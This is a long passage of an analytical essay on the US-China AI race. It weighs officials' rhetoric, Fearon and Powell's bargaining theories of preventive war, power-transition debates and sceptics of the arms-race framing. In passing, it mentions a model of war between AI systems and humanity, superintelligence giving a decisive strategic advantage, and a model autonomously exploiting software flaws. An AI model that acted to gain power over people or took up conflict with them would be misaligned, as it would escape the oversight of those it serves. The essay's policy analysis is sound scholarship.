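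### Winning as the White House describes it

The American government says less about caution. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance", which the introduction compares to the space race. The plan calls for turning the country's lead in data centres, computing hardware and models into "an enduring global alliance". In *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Vivek Chilukuri sees a tension between seeking dominance and asking allies to build on American technology. Foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies.

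Bessent used starker language on 8 September 2026, telling an audience in Washington, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." He added that the defence budget would be no protection if China pulled away. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* notes that he seemed to be addressing Americans who don't want data centres near their homes, so his remarks were partly an attempt to win them over.

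On 13 September, a day after Amodei's call to slow down, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) also reports his view that winning would help with the risks. He said that week that he was not worried about AI causing human extinction, but that the United States would be in a very bad position if it lost the race, although he thought it was about a year ahead, according to Exame's *'Meu foco é vencer a China'* (2026). Two weeks later, he and Xi Jinping, China's president, had just agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump still ruled out working together on the technology. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying, "When you're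 leading, you don't open it up to each other."

If Trump is right that the United States leads by a year, it already has the smallest lead that Anthropic hoped to secure by 2028, and half of what Aschenbrenner wanted. Anthropic and Aschenbrenner wanted a lead so that the country would have time to be careful, while Trump treats the lead as a reason to keep going. Amodei has said that he agrees with Bessent about the grave danger of a Chinese lead, but he concludes that democracies can slow down, though only by as much as they are ahead. People can therefore accept every premise on the list and still disagree about whether to hurry.

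### The same argument in Beijing

Chinese leaders describe an American lead in AI as one country's attempt to keep for itself a technology that should belong to everyone. Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he has also offered to help developing countries build their own AI and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS states. At the September summit in Washington, he called for AI to stay "under human control" and for the United States and China to avoid a zero-sum contest, according to Business Today.

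Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, was blunter, though he doesn't speak for the government. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as saying that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", and that this is why it is so committed to AI leadership. He also suggested that China could use its control of rare earths, which electronics makers need, to stop the United States.

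Xi has been more direct with his own party than with foreign audiences. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, to "face up to the gap" in AI and "firmly seize the initiative". Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, cited this to a US Senate subcommittee as evidence that China means to catch up and overtake (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). He may be right, but a government that only wanted to avoid being at America's mercy would give the same order.

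An official in Beijing could adopt the American argument almost unchanged. The official could reason that AI will bring great power, that whoever gets there first may set lasting terms, and that the Americans will build it whatever China does, since their president has said so. The Americans talk openly of global dominance and deny China the best chips, and Anthropic hopes that a large lead will give Washington leverage over Beijing on trade and "strategic competition". When Anthropic's Mythos Preview model proved able to find and exploit software flaws by itself in April 2026, one Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun". The official would have to believe that China would do badly under American terms, but not that one-party rule is better than democracy.

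Americans can reply that they have the better case, even if China can make the same argument. Voters can remove an American government and newspapers can attack it, whereas the Chinese government has interned Uyghurs on a vast scale and punishes dissent. Many people in other countries would find that reply persuasive, even if they share Chilukuri's doubts about depending on Washington. But it gives Beijing no reason to accept second place, so American policymakers who act on the danger of falling behind have to expect China to do the same.

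### From a better model to domination

Amodei warns that China is authoritarian and might lead in AI, so it could dominate democracies by force. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks this warning skips most of the steps. He asks what China would lead in, since one country might have the model that scores best on hard mathematics while another has better robots or uses AI in more of its factories. To give one country power over another, an advantage has to work reliably outside tests and beat the other side's countermeasures, and the leading country has to deploy it on a large scale before the next release wipes it out.

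Some of the best evidence for this comes from Chhabra, an advocate of the American lead. He told the senators that China's manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice the size of America's, that it can build over 200 times as many ships, and that in 2024 it added more than ten times as much generating capacity. He thought China might be far better placed than the United States to turn powerful AI into military strength. But according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power in May 2025 and China had 15%. It isn't obvious which country would win a war between them.

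Cyberattack gives advocates a better reply, because it needs no factories. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built something like Mythos Preview first, Beijing could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. Anthropic expects that a government could use such a capability within weeks. A lead of a few months could plausibly do serious harm this way, but break-ins and sabotage would not leave a country in a position nearly as hopeless as the one in which Arden accepted Brill's terms. That would take something like the decisive advantage that Aschenbrenner predicted.

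The gap in the argument also weakens the American hope that a lead would let democracies write the world's rules. If a year's lead wouldn't let China dominate democracies, it wouldn't give democracies that power for long either. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, commenting on the AI Action Plan, made the related point that it will be hard to say when the United States has won without knowing where the race is going.

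### Would someone build it regardless?

"We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," Bessent said. If he is right, American restraint would only change who develops advanced AI first. But Anthropic says that Chinese developers have stayed close by smuggling American chips and copying American models. To the extent that this is true, they would have less to copy if the Americans slowed down, much as ChinaTalk argued. The Chinese foreign ministry rejects the charge and says the country's progress comes from its own technological strength, as Soha's *Mỹ ‘sẽ không còn tương lai’ nếu thua Trung Quốc* reported. If the ministry is right, an American pause would do less to slow China, so its denial supports Bessent's premise better than Anthropic's accusation does.

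Even a correct prediction about China wouldn't settle what to do, as a small calculation shows. Suppose Arden values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and Brill's success at 0.5. If both countries are careful, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the winner has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI. A country that hurries runs a 20% risk if it wins. If only one hurries, it has an 80% chance of finishing first, but if both do, the chances are even again. The outcomes are worth this much to Arden:

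| | Brill is careful | Brill hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Arden is careful | 0.675 | 0.50 |
| Arden hurries | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Arden does better by hurrying whatever Brill does, as advocates of staying ahead would expect. If Brill's values mirror Arden's, Brill reasons the same way. So both hurry and end up with 0.60, when they could have had 0.675. Following the duty to stay ahead benefits one country if the other's choice is fixed, but leaves both worse off if both follow it.

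Arden's choice also depends on how much it values Brill's success. If it put that value above about 0.7, it would do better to stay careful as long as Brill did too. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why people who agree about every danger can still disagree about whether to hurry. Someone who regards Chinese predominance as unpleasant but survivable should accept much less risk to prevent it than someone who shares Bessent's view that nothing else would matter.

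### Losing the balance at home

The case for a democratic winner depends on the winner staying democratic. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could let a small group seize power inside the leading state. Katzke and Futerman raised the same danger for a secret government project, but the danger doesn't depend on secrecy. Overthrowing a constitution takes help from many people, some of whom will refuse.

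Amodei expects AI to be the main source of national power, and *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If AI gives a government that much power over a foreign army, it also gives it power over citizens, who have no army. Amodei worries about this in the United States too. He warns that an automated drone force might obey unlawful orders that human professionals would be more likely to reject. AI could also infer intimate details of everyone's life from data that the American government can already buy. Anthropic fears that AI will free the Chinese state from its need for human enforcers, but the United States also relies on that need as a safeguard, along with its courts and elections.

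One reply is that laws can replace the safeguard. Amodei would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and subject those meant for foreign wars to oversight by courts and legislation. He would also guarantee that anyone in a legal dispute with the government could use AI at least as good as the government's. These proposals are sensible, but he also complains that Congress can take several years to act, and a country racing to build AI has less time to pass such laws.

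A stronger reply is that an American lead is still preferable, even if freedom has a poor chance of surviving it, because a one-party state has already taken away the freedom that a democracy only might lose. This is reasonable as far as it goes, but Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" does not specify who inside the United States would win. A policy for staying ahead should still weigh the risk of a seizure of power at home, especially if haste or secrecy makes one easier.

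The rival might be a company, if one grew too strong for the government to overrule. Segal reports that private investment in AI in the United States passed $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The leading companies also understand their systems better than regulators do. Segal thinks they could cut weaker countries off from their models in a dispute over tax or content rules, and that with superintelligence they could seize power outright. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that an "extraordinary transfer of power" from governments to a few corporations and individuals was already under way (Mint, *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*).

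Governments still have courts, police and large contracts. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, showing that the state could hurt a leading developer. But American forces were using Anthropic's Claude in operations in Iran at the time, so the state also depended on the company it was punishing. Segal concludes that the balance of power between the two is unsettled.

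Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, cites the British East India Company as an example of a business that took on some state powers. He worries that soon neither governments nor companies will be safe to trust with AI on their own, and he wants checks on both. Anthropic has a trust, independent of its investors, meant to hold it to its mission, but he thinks the industry needs stronger arrangements, which an American lead over China wouldn't provide.

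## The view that a shift in power is dangerous whoever gains

Some political scientists who study war think it matters less whether the United States or China wins the AI race than people in either country who fear falling behind believe. They treat governments as rational bargainers, and argue that when one country is about to gain a great deal of power over another, the other has a reason to attack while it still can, even if the rising country is a democracy that means no harm.

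### Why rational governments fight

War destroys money, cities and lives that both sides want to keep. The two governments could have avoided these losses by agreeing beforehand to the terms on which the war ends. James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) what stops governments from reaching such agreements.

Suppose that Arden and Brill both claim a province worth 1. Arden has a 60% chance of winning a war, which would do 0.1 of damage to each country. Fighting is then worth 0.5 to Arden and 0.3 to Brill, so both would be better off with any division that gives Arden between 0.5 and 0.7. If Arden grows stronger, the range of acceptable deals moves in its favour but doesn't disappear. A deal is also still possible if Arden is greedy, since even a conqueror gains by taking the same share without a fight. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides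 missed a deal that both preferred. Pointing to a country's strength or ambition, or to the lack of a world government, isn't enough.

One reason is that governments have private information about their own forces, and they often gain by hiding or exaggerating their strength. *Rationalist Theories of War*, a set of lecture notes by the political scientist Branislav Slantchev, gives the example of Korea in 1950. The United States wanted to invade the North but not to fight China, so it looked for signs that China would intervene. China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into Korea, marching only at night because American aircraft could have destroyed any troops that showed themselves. The Americans found no preparations, concluded that there were none, and ended up fighting the Chinese army. A government with a powerful AI system could face the same choice between revealing its strength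 and hiding it, since proving what the system can do might help a rival counter it.

Fearon's other reason, the commitment problem, can arise even when neither side has secrets. He describes two gunslingers who both prefer living in peace to fighting a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise. A country that is gaining power is in a similar position. It would gladly promise to limit its future demands in return for being left alone now, but once it is stronger it will have reason to demand more, and nobody will be able to enforce the promise.

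Fearon adds that the declining country attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, Americans worried about having to bargain with a country that controlled so much of the world's oil, not about Iraqi troops landing in the United States. Similarly, a Chinese government could be sure that America would never invade and still dread having to settle every future dispute over trade or Taiwan on American terms.

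### How steep a decline has to be

Most declines don't lead to war, and the theory gives a condition for when one should. Suppose that Arden and Brill now compete for a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year, and that a war this year would decide who gets both. Arden is stronger this year and has a 90% chance of winning, but it is about to weaken relative to Brill. Arden would lose 0.2 from the fighting whether or not it won. Attacking is therefore worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.6 to Arden.

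To keep the peace, Brill can offer Arden all of this year's prize, which is worth 1. It can't credibly offer much of next year's, because by then it will give Arden only enough to deter an attack, which is roughly Arden's chance of winning at that point. If that chance is 40%, peace is worth about 1.4 to Arden, so it attacks. Both countries would have preferred a deal that gave Arden all of this year's prize and 0.7 of next year's. Arden would have had 1.7 and Brill 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 at most that Brill can expect from a war. But Arden can't rely on such a deal, because it knows that Brill could keep 0.6 of next year's prize for itself.

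How far Arden's chances must fall before it attacks depends on what war costs:

| Cost of war to Arden | Value of attacking now | Arden attacks if its later chance of winning is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | below 60% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | below 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | never, since this year's prize alone is worth more |

Robert Powell's general rule in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) is that war follows when the amount the rising side can secure by force grows, from one period to the next, by more than peace would save. In the example, leaving Brill's own losses aside, a war this year would give it a tenth of two prizes, or 0.2, and would destroy another 0.2. If Brill's chance of winning next year is 50%, the amount it can secure rises from 0.2 to 0.5. This increase of 0.3 exceeds the 0.2 that peace would save, so there is a war. If its chance is 30%, the increase is 0.1 and the two countries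 can make a deal.

Real rivalries don't end after two years. Fearon's own version continues without end, with the rising state making the demands. Let p₁ and p₂ be its chances of winning now and later, c the cost of war to the declining state, and δ the weight, between 0 and 1, that each state gives to one period compared with the period before it. The declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

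As δ gets close to 1, the right-hand side almost vanishes, so governments that care about the distant future will fight over quite small shifts. This is partly because the war costs a fixed sum, which looks trivial beside an endless stream of prizes. Powell changes that assumption and has war permanently destroy a fraction d of everything at stake. If the probability of victory then shifts by Δ, very patient states fight when

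Δ(1 − d) > d

A war that would destroy a fifth of the prize is worth fighting to prevent a fall of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of winning. If it would destroy a third, the fall has to exceed 50 points. If it would destroy half, even a fall from certain victory to certain defeat isn't enough. People who expect AI to cause a preventive war therefore have to believe that the shift would be enormous, or that the attacker would expect the war to destroy fairly little of the prize.

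The shift also has to be fast, because the danger depends on how much power moves before the two sides can bargain again. If Brill overtook Arden over thirty years, Brill could make up for each of Arden's small losses with a small concession, but that gets harder if the whole change happens in one year. This is why the theory matters for AI in particular. Aschenbrenner's century of military progress in less than a decade, if it happened, would be about as sudden a shift as any in history, whereas an AI that spread slowly through the economy would give rivals time to adjust. Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses the same model to study a war between AI systems and people, and proposes capping increases in AI capabilities so that power moves more slowly. A cap might calm the trailing side in a rivalry between states for the same reason.

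Powell shows that an advantage from striking first works in much the same way as a decline. A government that waits becomes weaker because its rival can then strike first. If whichever country attacks first has a 60% chance of winning, and war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, no division of the territory would make both prefer peace to attacking. A cyberattack that works only until the other side repairs its software could conceivably create this situation. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves, because Europe's leaders believed strongly in them in 1914 but had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks they leave less room for a deal, which makes other problems more dangerous.

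### Parity, preponderance and decline

Bargaining theory explains how a shift in power could lead to war, but older theories contradict one another about which distributions of power are dangerous. Classical balance-of-power theorists such as Hans Morgenthau thought the danger was preponderance, in which one state is much stronger than the rest. In their view, equality restrains every state because it makes war look damaging and unlikely to succeed. A. F. K. Organski, who developed power transition theory and later tested it with Jacek Kugler, thought the reverse. In his view, a dominant state has no need to fight, and weaker states would be foolish to try. War becomes likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the dominant state and thinks it can change the rules.

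Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, found that each camp had identified one of two effects of one side getting stronger. The weaker side becomes more willing to accept any particular demand, as Organski said. But the stronger side also demands more, which is why the balance-of-power theorist Arnold Wolfers distrusted the hegemony "even of those deemed peace-loving". When Powell put both effects into a bargaining model in which neither state knew how willing the other was to fight, neither camp was right. The risk of war depended on the gap between a state's share of the power and its share of the benefits. Two equally powerful states are safe if they hold equal shares of the benefits, and a state with nine tenths of the power is safe if it already has about nine tenths of the benefits. The risk of war rises when a state could expect to win much more by fighting than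 it already holds. The model covers only two states, though, and keeps their relative power fixed, so it can't show what happens while one is overtaking the other.

Robert Gilpin had made a similar argument without the mathematics. In *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, Gilpin (1988) traces the idea to Thucydides, the Athenian historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Athens' growing power and the alarm this caused in Sparta. In Gilpin's account, technology had changed the sources of power. Sparta relied on its army and lived off farms worked by slaves, while ships and trade were making Athens rich. The Spartans could hardly copy Athens without risking a slave revolt. They came to believe that time was against them, and from then on the question was when to fight. Some historians think Athens had already peaked by then, but the Spartans went to war because they believed otherwise.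 Gilpin concedes that his theory predicts neither when such a war will start nor who will start it.

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argues that the state most likely to start a major war is a strong military power that expects to decline deeply and inevitably. He thinks it would make no sense for Organski's rising challenger to attack early, because it could win more, with smaller losses, by waiting. Where there are several great powers, he expects a declining state to attack only if it is clearly stronger than each of the others, because it may have to fight a coalition. Where there are only two, a declining state might attack even if it is only as strong as its rival, and sometimes even if it is weaker.

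Copeland's objection to Organski is a good one and agrees with Fearon and Powell, in whose models a rising state also has every reason to keep the peace. But Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point to Germany and Japan in the Second World War as states that were rising when they went to war. Copeland would dispute at least the German case, because he thinks German leaders saw decline ahead. The statistical record also hasn't settled the older quarrel over whether parity or preponderance is more likely to set off military disputes, and researchers still disagree, according to *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025).

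An American official who consulted these theorists about AI would get contradictory advice:

| Theory | A large American lead in AI | China draws level |
|---|---|---|
| Classical balance of power | Dangerous, because nothing restrains Washington | Safer, because each restrains the other |
| Organski and Kugler | Safer, because China can't expect to win | Dangerous, especially if China dislikes the existing rules |
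| Gilpin, and Powell's 1996 model | Dangerous if America could now win far more than it has | Dangerous if China still has much less than it could now win |
| Copeland | Dangerous if China expects to keep falling behind | Dangerous if Washington expects to go on losing ground |

Of these theories, power transition theory therefore gives the most support to those who favor an American lead, and classical balance-of-power theory gives the least. For Copeland, the direction of change matters, so the same twelve-month lead could frighten Beijing if it were growing or Washington if it were shrinking. Because only the United States and China are near the frontier of AI, Copeland's argument about a world of two great powers may also apply, and China could then be dangerous even in second place. Applying that argument here is a stretch, since Copeland was writing about overall military power and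 there are more than two nuclear-armed states.

A lead in AI also may not amount to a lead in power. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (preprint, August 2026) argues that scholars tend to treat AI as a separate capability, when it may change where power comes from. Power transition theory traces national power to population, economic strength and political capacity, so the paper examines how AI might affect each of them. AI could shift power toward either the United States or China. China has about four times as many people as the United States, and AI that could do the work of millions would reduce that advantage. But China also has much more industry that could use AI, so it could gain more than the United States even with slightly worse models.

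A paper that OpenAI published in February 2026, based partly on interviews with former US defence secretaries and national security advisers, makes a similar argument. According to Laird's (2026) summary in *AI and International Security*, it argues that AI will affect security mainly by changing the foundations of national power, and less through autonomous weapons or cyberattacks. If so, AI resembles the ships and trade that favoured Athens, and the shift may take years to become visible. Under bargaining theory, such a slow shift would be less likely than a new weapon to cause a sudden war, though in Gilpin's account the Spartans became desperate over a slow change too.

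### Why a promise of restraint may not survive superintelligence

In September 2025, the researcher Oscar Delaney applied Fearon's theory to superintelligence in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* and became more worried. Ordinary treaties have some force because a country that breaks one loses trade, allies and trust. But Delaney thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would have a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Nobody could then punish it for breaking promises it had made before it gained that advantage.

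In Delaney's account, the trouble comes more from the leading country's inability to guarantee how it will behave than from the technology. If that country could somehow prove that it would share its new wealth and leave others alone, its rivals would much prefer that to risking a nuclear war. Because it can't, they have a selfish reason to stop it beforehand. (Delaney calls the result pre-emptive war, though it would be preventive.) He notes that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make essentially the same argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

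Private information adds to the danger. Satellites can help estimate the size of a data centre, but they can't reveal which algorithms it runs, and developers may keep their best models to themselves for longer. Delaney thinks more openness would probably reduce the risk of war, though he admits that it could backfire. A government that is calm only because it doesn't know how far behind it is could decide to attack once it finds out. Fearon's model of preventive war supports that caution, since both sides in it agree exactly on who is stronger and who soon will be.

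Delaney also suggests two ways to make promises more believable. If AI led to reliable lie detectors, leaders could show that they meant to keep the treaties they signed. That would help with deception but do little about the commitment problem, because a president who is sincere when signing may later change their mind or leave office. Delaney's other idea is to build a superintelligence that would refuse to help its country disempower others. This would address the commitment problem by removing the country's ability to break its promise. But the rival would need proof that the refusal was real and that nobody could train it out later, and it would have to get that proof from a very closely guarded computer system.

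Readers who commented on the essay were sceptical. One had looked into the question and put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10%, because even a superintelligence would find it very hard to disable a rival's nuclear forces reliably. This reader thought other governments would probably doubt it too, and so wouldn't see a rival's superintelligence as grounds for war. Another expected superintelligence to look like a harmless commercial product for a long time, with military uses that began almost unnoticed. This second reader thought rivals would be less alarmed than they were by nuclear weapons, and would react more as they did when armed forces adopted computers.

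In the worked example, changing these estimates can change whether Arden attacks. Suppose that Arden would keep its 90% chance of winning if Brill's AI brought no decisive advantage, but would have no chance if it did. If Arden thinks the odds of such an advantage are even, its expected chance of winning next year is 45%. If it puts them at 10%, its expected chance is 81%. If the losses from fighting are set at 0.2, Arden attacks in the first case but not in the second. If they are set at 0.5, it doesn't attack in either. So even someone who accepts Delaney's estimate needn't expect a war if the losses from fighting look large enough. The estimate is also conditional on superintelligence arriving, and a government unsure of that would have less reason to attack.

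The trailing government will act on the odds it believes in. Even if the sceptical readers are right about superintelligence, they could be wrong about how Beijing sees it, particularly when American officials keep saying in public that nothing else will matter once somebody wins. Bessent was speaking to Americans, but Chinese officials can read his speeches too. If the shift really were invisible, as the second reader expected, that would remove the motive for an attack for a while. But the trailing country might then discover its position all at once, and sudden changes of that kind are the most dangerous according to the theory.

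### Winning as the provocation

People who fear falling behind agree with much of this. They too think the country in second place might have to live on the winner's terms for good, but they conclude that their own country should get further ahead, faster. On the bargaining account, a country that gets ahead gives its rival a motive to stop it. That motive strengthens as the lead gets larger and grows faster. Of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, the one it considers better, in which America has a large and growing lead, would therefore be the more dangerous, at least if China expected the lead to be decisive.

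Who gains could matter a great deal, because some winners would behave better than others. Fearon's model leaves this out by assuming that the rising state always takes as much as its strength allows, and that both sides know it. Suppose instead that Arden trusted Brill to give it 0.7 of next year's prize out of decency, even after Arden's own chance of winning had dropped to 40%. Peace would then be worth 1.7 to Arden, and it wouldn't attack. A reputation for restraint therefore reduces the danger, but the trailing country has to believe in it, and has to trust whoever governs its rival later. Many Americans believe that their country would use superiority well, but this can't reassure Beijing unless Beijing believes it too, and talk of global dominance doesn't help persuade it.

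Fearon also mentions that a rising state could reduce the risk of attack by limiting its own growth or handing over some of its gains. European powers once did this under the name of "compensation". A state that had won territory was expected to let the others gain some too, so that they had less reason to attack. Selling advanced chips to China could serve the same purpose, though it looks like a blunder to anyone who fears falling behind.

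But chips are a source of power, and giving up a source of power creates another commitment problem. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands that Stalin wanted to defend Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use the stronger position to demand more. The Soviet Union invaded, though both countries would rather have avoided war. Washington could similarly fear that China would use American chips to take the lead and then set terms itself. Compensation therefore works best in small amounts, which don't suddenly leave either side at the other's mercy.

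This view also differs from the fear of racing. People worried about safety expect the most corner-cutting in a close race. But if two countries race as fast as they can and stay level, power hardly shifts between them, so the motive for preventive war is weak.

Powell describes one way an even race could lead to war. Staying level costs money, and if the arms race is going to last forever, one side may decide that a war to end it would be cheaper. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of keeping enough forces ready to deter the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". In that case the race itself would cause the war, even though neither side was gaining on the other. AI may be less of a burden than Eisenhower's forces, since it also earns money, but the point weakens any claim that parity is safe.

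Even when power is shifting quickly, a declining state could avoid war if it could commit to fighting later. If Brill, the rising state, knew that Arden would go to war next year rather than accept harsher terms, it wouldn't demand them, and Arden would have no need to attack this year. Such threats are usually hard to believe, because fighting a stronger enemy is worse than giving in. Nuclear weapons make them somewhat more believable, since a country that is far behind in everything else can still do terrible damage. A rival's lead in AI would then frighten China into attacking only if it threatened to make China's nuclear weapons useless.

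## The view that both dangers are overstated

Many people doubt that AI will ever do that. Fearon is one of them, and some sceptics go further. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a camp of experts who expect AI to take over much of the work that people do, but not to enable any country to prevail over all the others or to cause human extinction. Anyone in that camp has little reason to worry about the race or the shift in power.

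People who expect more of AI can also see these dangers as overstated. They may think that the competition isn't an arms race, that nobody can win it permanently, or that calling it a race does more harm than the competition itself. These claims rest on different evidence, and none implies the others.

Some of that evidence dates from when AI was improving more slowly. METR measures progress by time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that an AI system completes in half its attempts. In September 2025, Amadori and colleagues put the doubling time at seven months, or a little over threefold growth in a year. In November 2026, METR put it at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year, on tasks that mostly involve software. Anyone who argues that rivals will have time to adjust has to account for this faster growth.

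### Counting the arms

Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) opens with "There is no AI arms race." Scharre points out that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon like a missile or a tank, and that most of its uses have nothing to do with war.

For a stricter test, he borrowed Michael Wallace's 1979 definition. Under it, an arms race occurs when two countries of roughly comparable strength, whose foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other, both increase their military spending abnormally fast because of each other rather than because of pressures at home. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5% a year, after inflation, normal. In an arms race, he put it above 10%, and sometimes as high as 20 or 25%.

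Scharre thought that the United States and China arguably met the conditions about strength and policy, but not the one about spending. One estimate put American defence spending on AI research at $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, or 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. The Pentagon's own AI budget request, evidently a narrower measure, rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, as the journalist Yi-Ling Liu reports in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That growth of about 31% a year does not by itself meet Wallace's test, which applies to the whole military budget. AI spending would have to rise by some $35 billion in a single year to lift the growth of a $700 billion budget from 5% to 10%. Military AI spending was far below that in 2024, though it may have risen a good deal since.

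The cause of the increase also matters under Wallace's definition. Liu describes how Palantir and Scale AI, two defence contractors, pressed for a bigger AI budget by pointing to China, and then won large contracts. If domestic companies drove the growth, that counts against calling it an arms race, although their pitch would hardly have worked on officials who weren't already worried about China.

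James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, adds that most of the competition is between private companies that make software for profit. In his view, there are so many statistics about AI, and so little agreement on which ones matter, that people can support any story about who is ahead by choosing the right ones. Lewis also thinks that AI is not easy to make lethal, though this was easier to believe before Anthropic built Mythos Preview.

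The comparison with electricity is less reassuring than it seems, because countries that were slow to industrialise lost power to those that weren't, as Scharre himself recalls. In 1790 China had about a third of the world's manufacturing output, and Europe and India had about a quarter each. By 1900 Europe had 62%, China 6% and India less than 2%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. China and India fell behind in manufacturing and then became militarily weak, without having lost an arms race. A country could therefore fail Wallace's test every year and still end up at a rival's mercy.

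Scharre also sees danger, though he thinks a security dilemma describes the situation better than an arms race does. Like Brundage, he fears that rivals will automate to keep up with each other until their leaders can't stop a war. He also expects them to cut corners on testing, as happened with the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 servicemembers. The programme's manager spoke of the need to meet a funding deadline, so haste can evidently kill people even without an arms race.

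Faster progress in AI doesn't affect Wallace's definition, because it is about budgets, but it does make Scharre's warnings more urgent. If a military takes two years to test a system, the time horizons of the newest models will grow about a hundredfold during the tests at METR's latest rate, compared with about elevenfold at the older rate. Few commanders would then want to field the old system, and some would be tempted to skip the tests on the new one.

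### A lead that leaks away

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, argue that a contest in AI has no clear end like the Moon landing in the space race. To win in any lasting sense, a country would have to use a temporary lead to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it into permanent submission. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern similarly asks advocates of racing what they would do after reaching AGI a year or two before China. Aschenbrenner had a plan, which was to offer China a deal from a position of overwhelming strength. Without a plan for using it, a lead may soon be lost, and some advocates who do have a plan may be proposing a war without saying so.

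Arbel and Tokson also argue that a country that races ahead can help its rival advance too. OpenAI did not disclose its methods when it released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024. But the release showed that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had mastered it too and released R1. Knowledge also spreads when researchers change jobs, companies publish papers, and spies steal unpublished work. Developers can also train a model on a rival's outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges for this purpose.

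Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which chipmakers use to print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on capital and on manufacturing skill that nobody can learn from a paper. This exception complicates their argument because AI runs on such chips and the United States has most of them. A rival that copies an algorithm in four months may still lack the chips to use it on the same scale.

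In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl objects, much as Bauschard did, that there is more than one contest. He thinks the most likely outcome is an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with the United States ahead in the most capable models and China ahead in putting cheaper ones to use. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races, including one to build AI into national security organisations and another to build it into the economy. But having several contests doesn't make any of them harmless. *The Great AI Game*, a study from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, also rejects the idea of a single race, but it lists autonomous targeting and highly automated manufacturing among the capabilities already in use.

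The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives the history behind this view in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that general-purpose technologies change the balance of power mainly by spreading across an economy, and that the country that invents them or dominates the newest industry may gain less than the one that uses them most widely. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States did more to spread machine tools and standard parts through its industries, and it became the leading economic power. In the 1980s Japan looked set to overtake the United States through its strength in electronics and semiconductors, but it never did, partly because American businesses adopted computers more widely. Ding argues that a country needs many ordinary engineers who can fit the technology to local uses, as well as a few brilliant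 laboratories.

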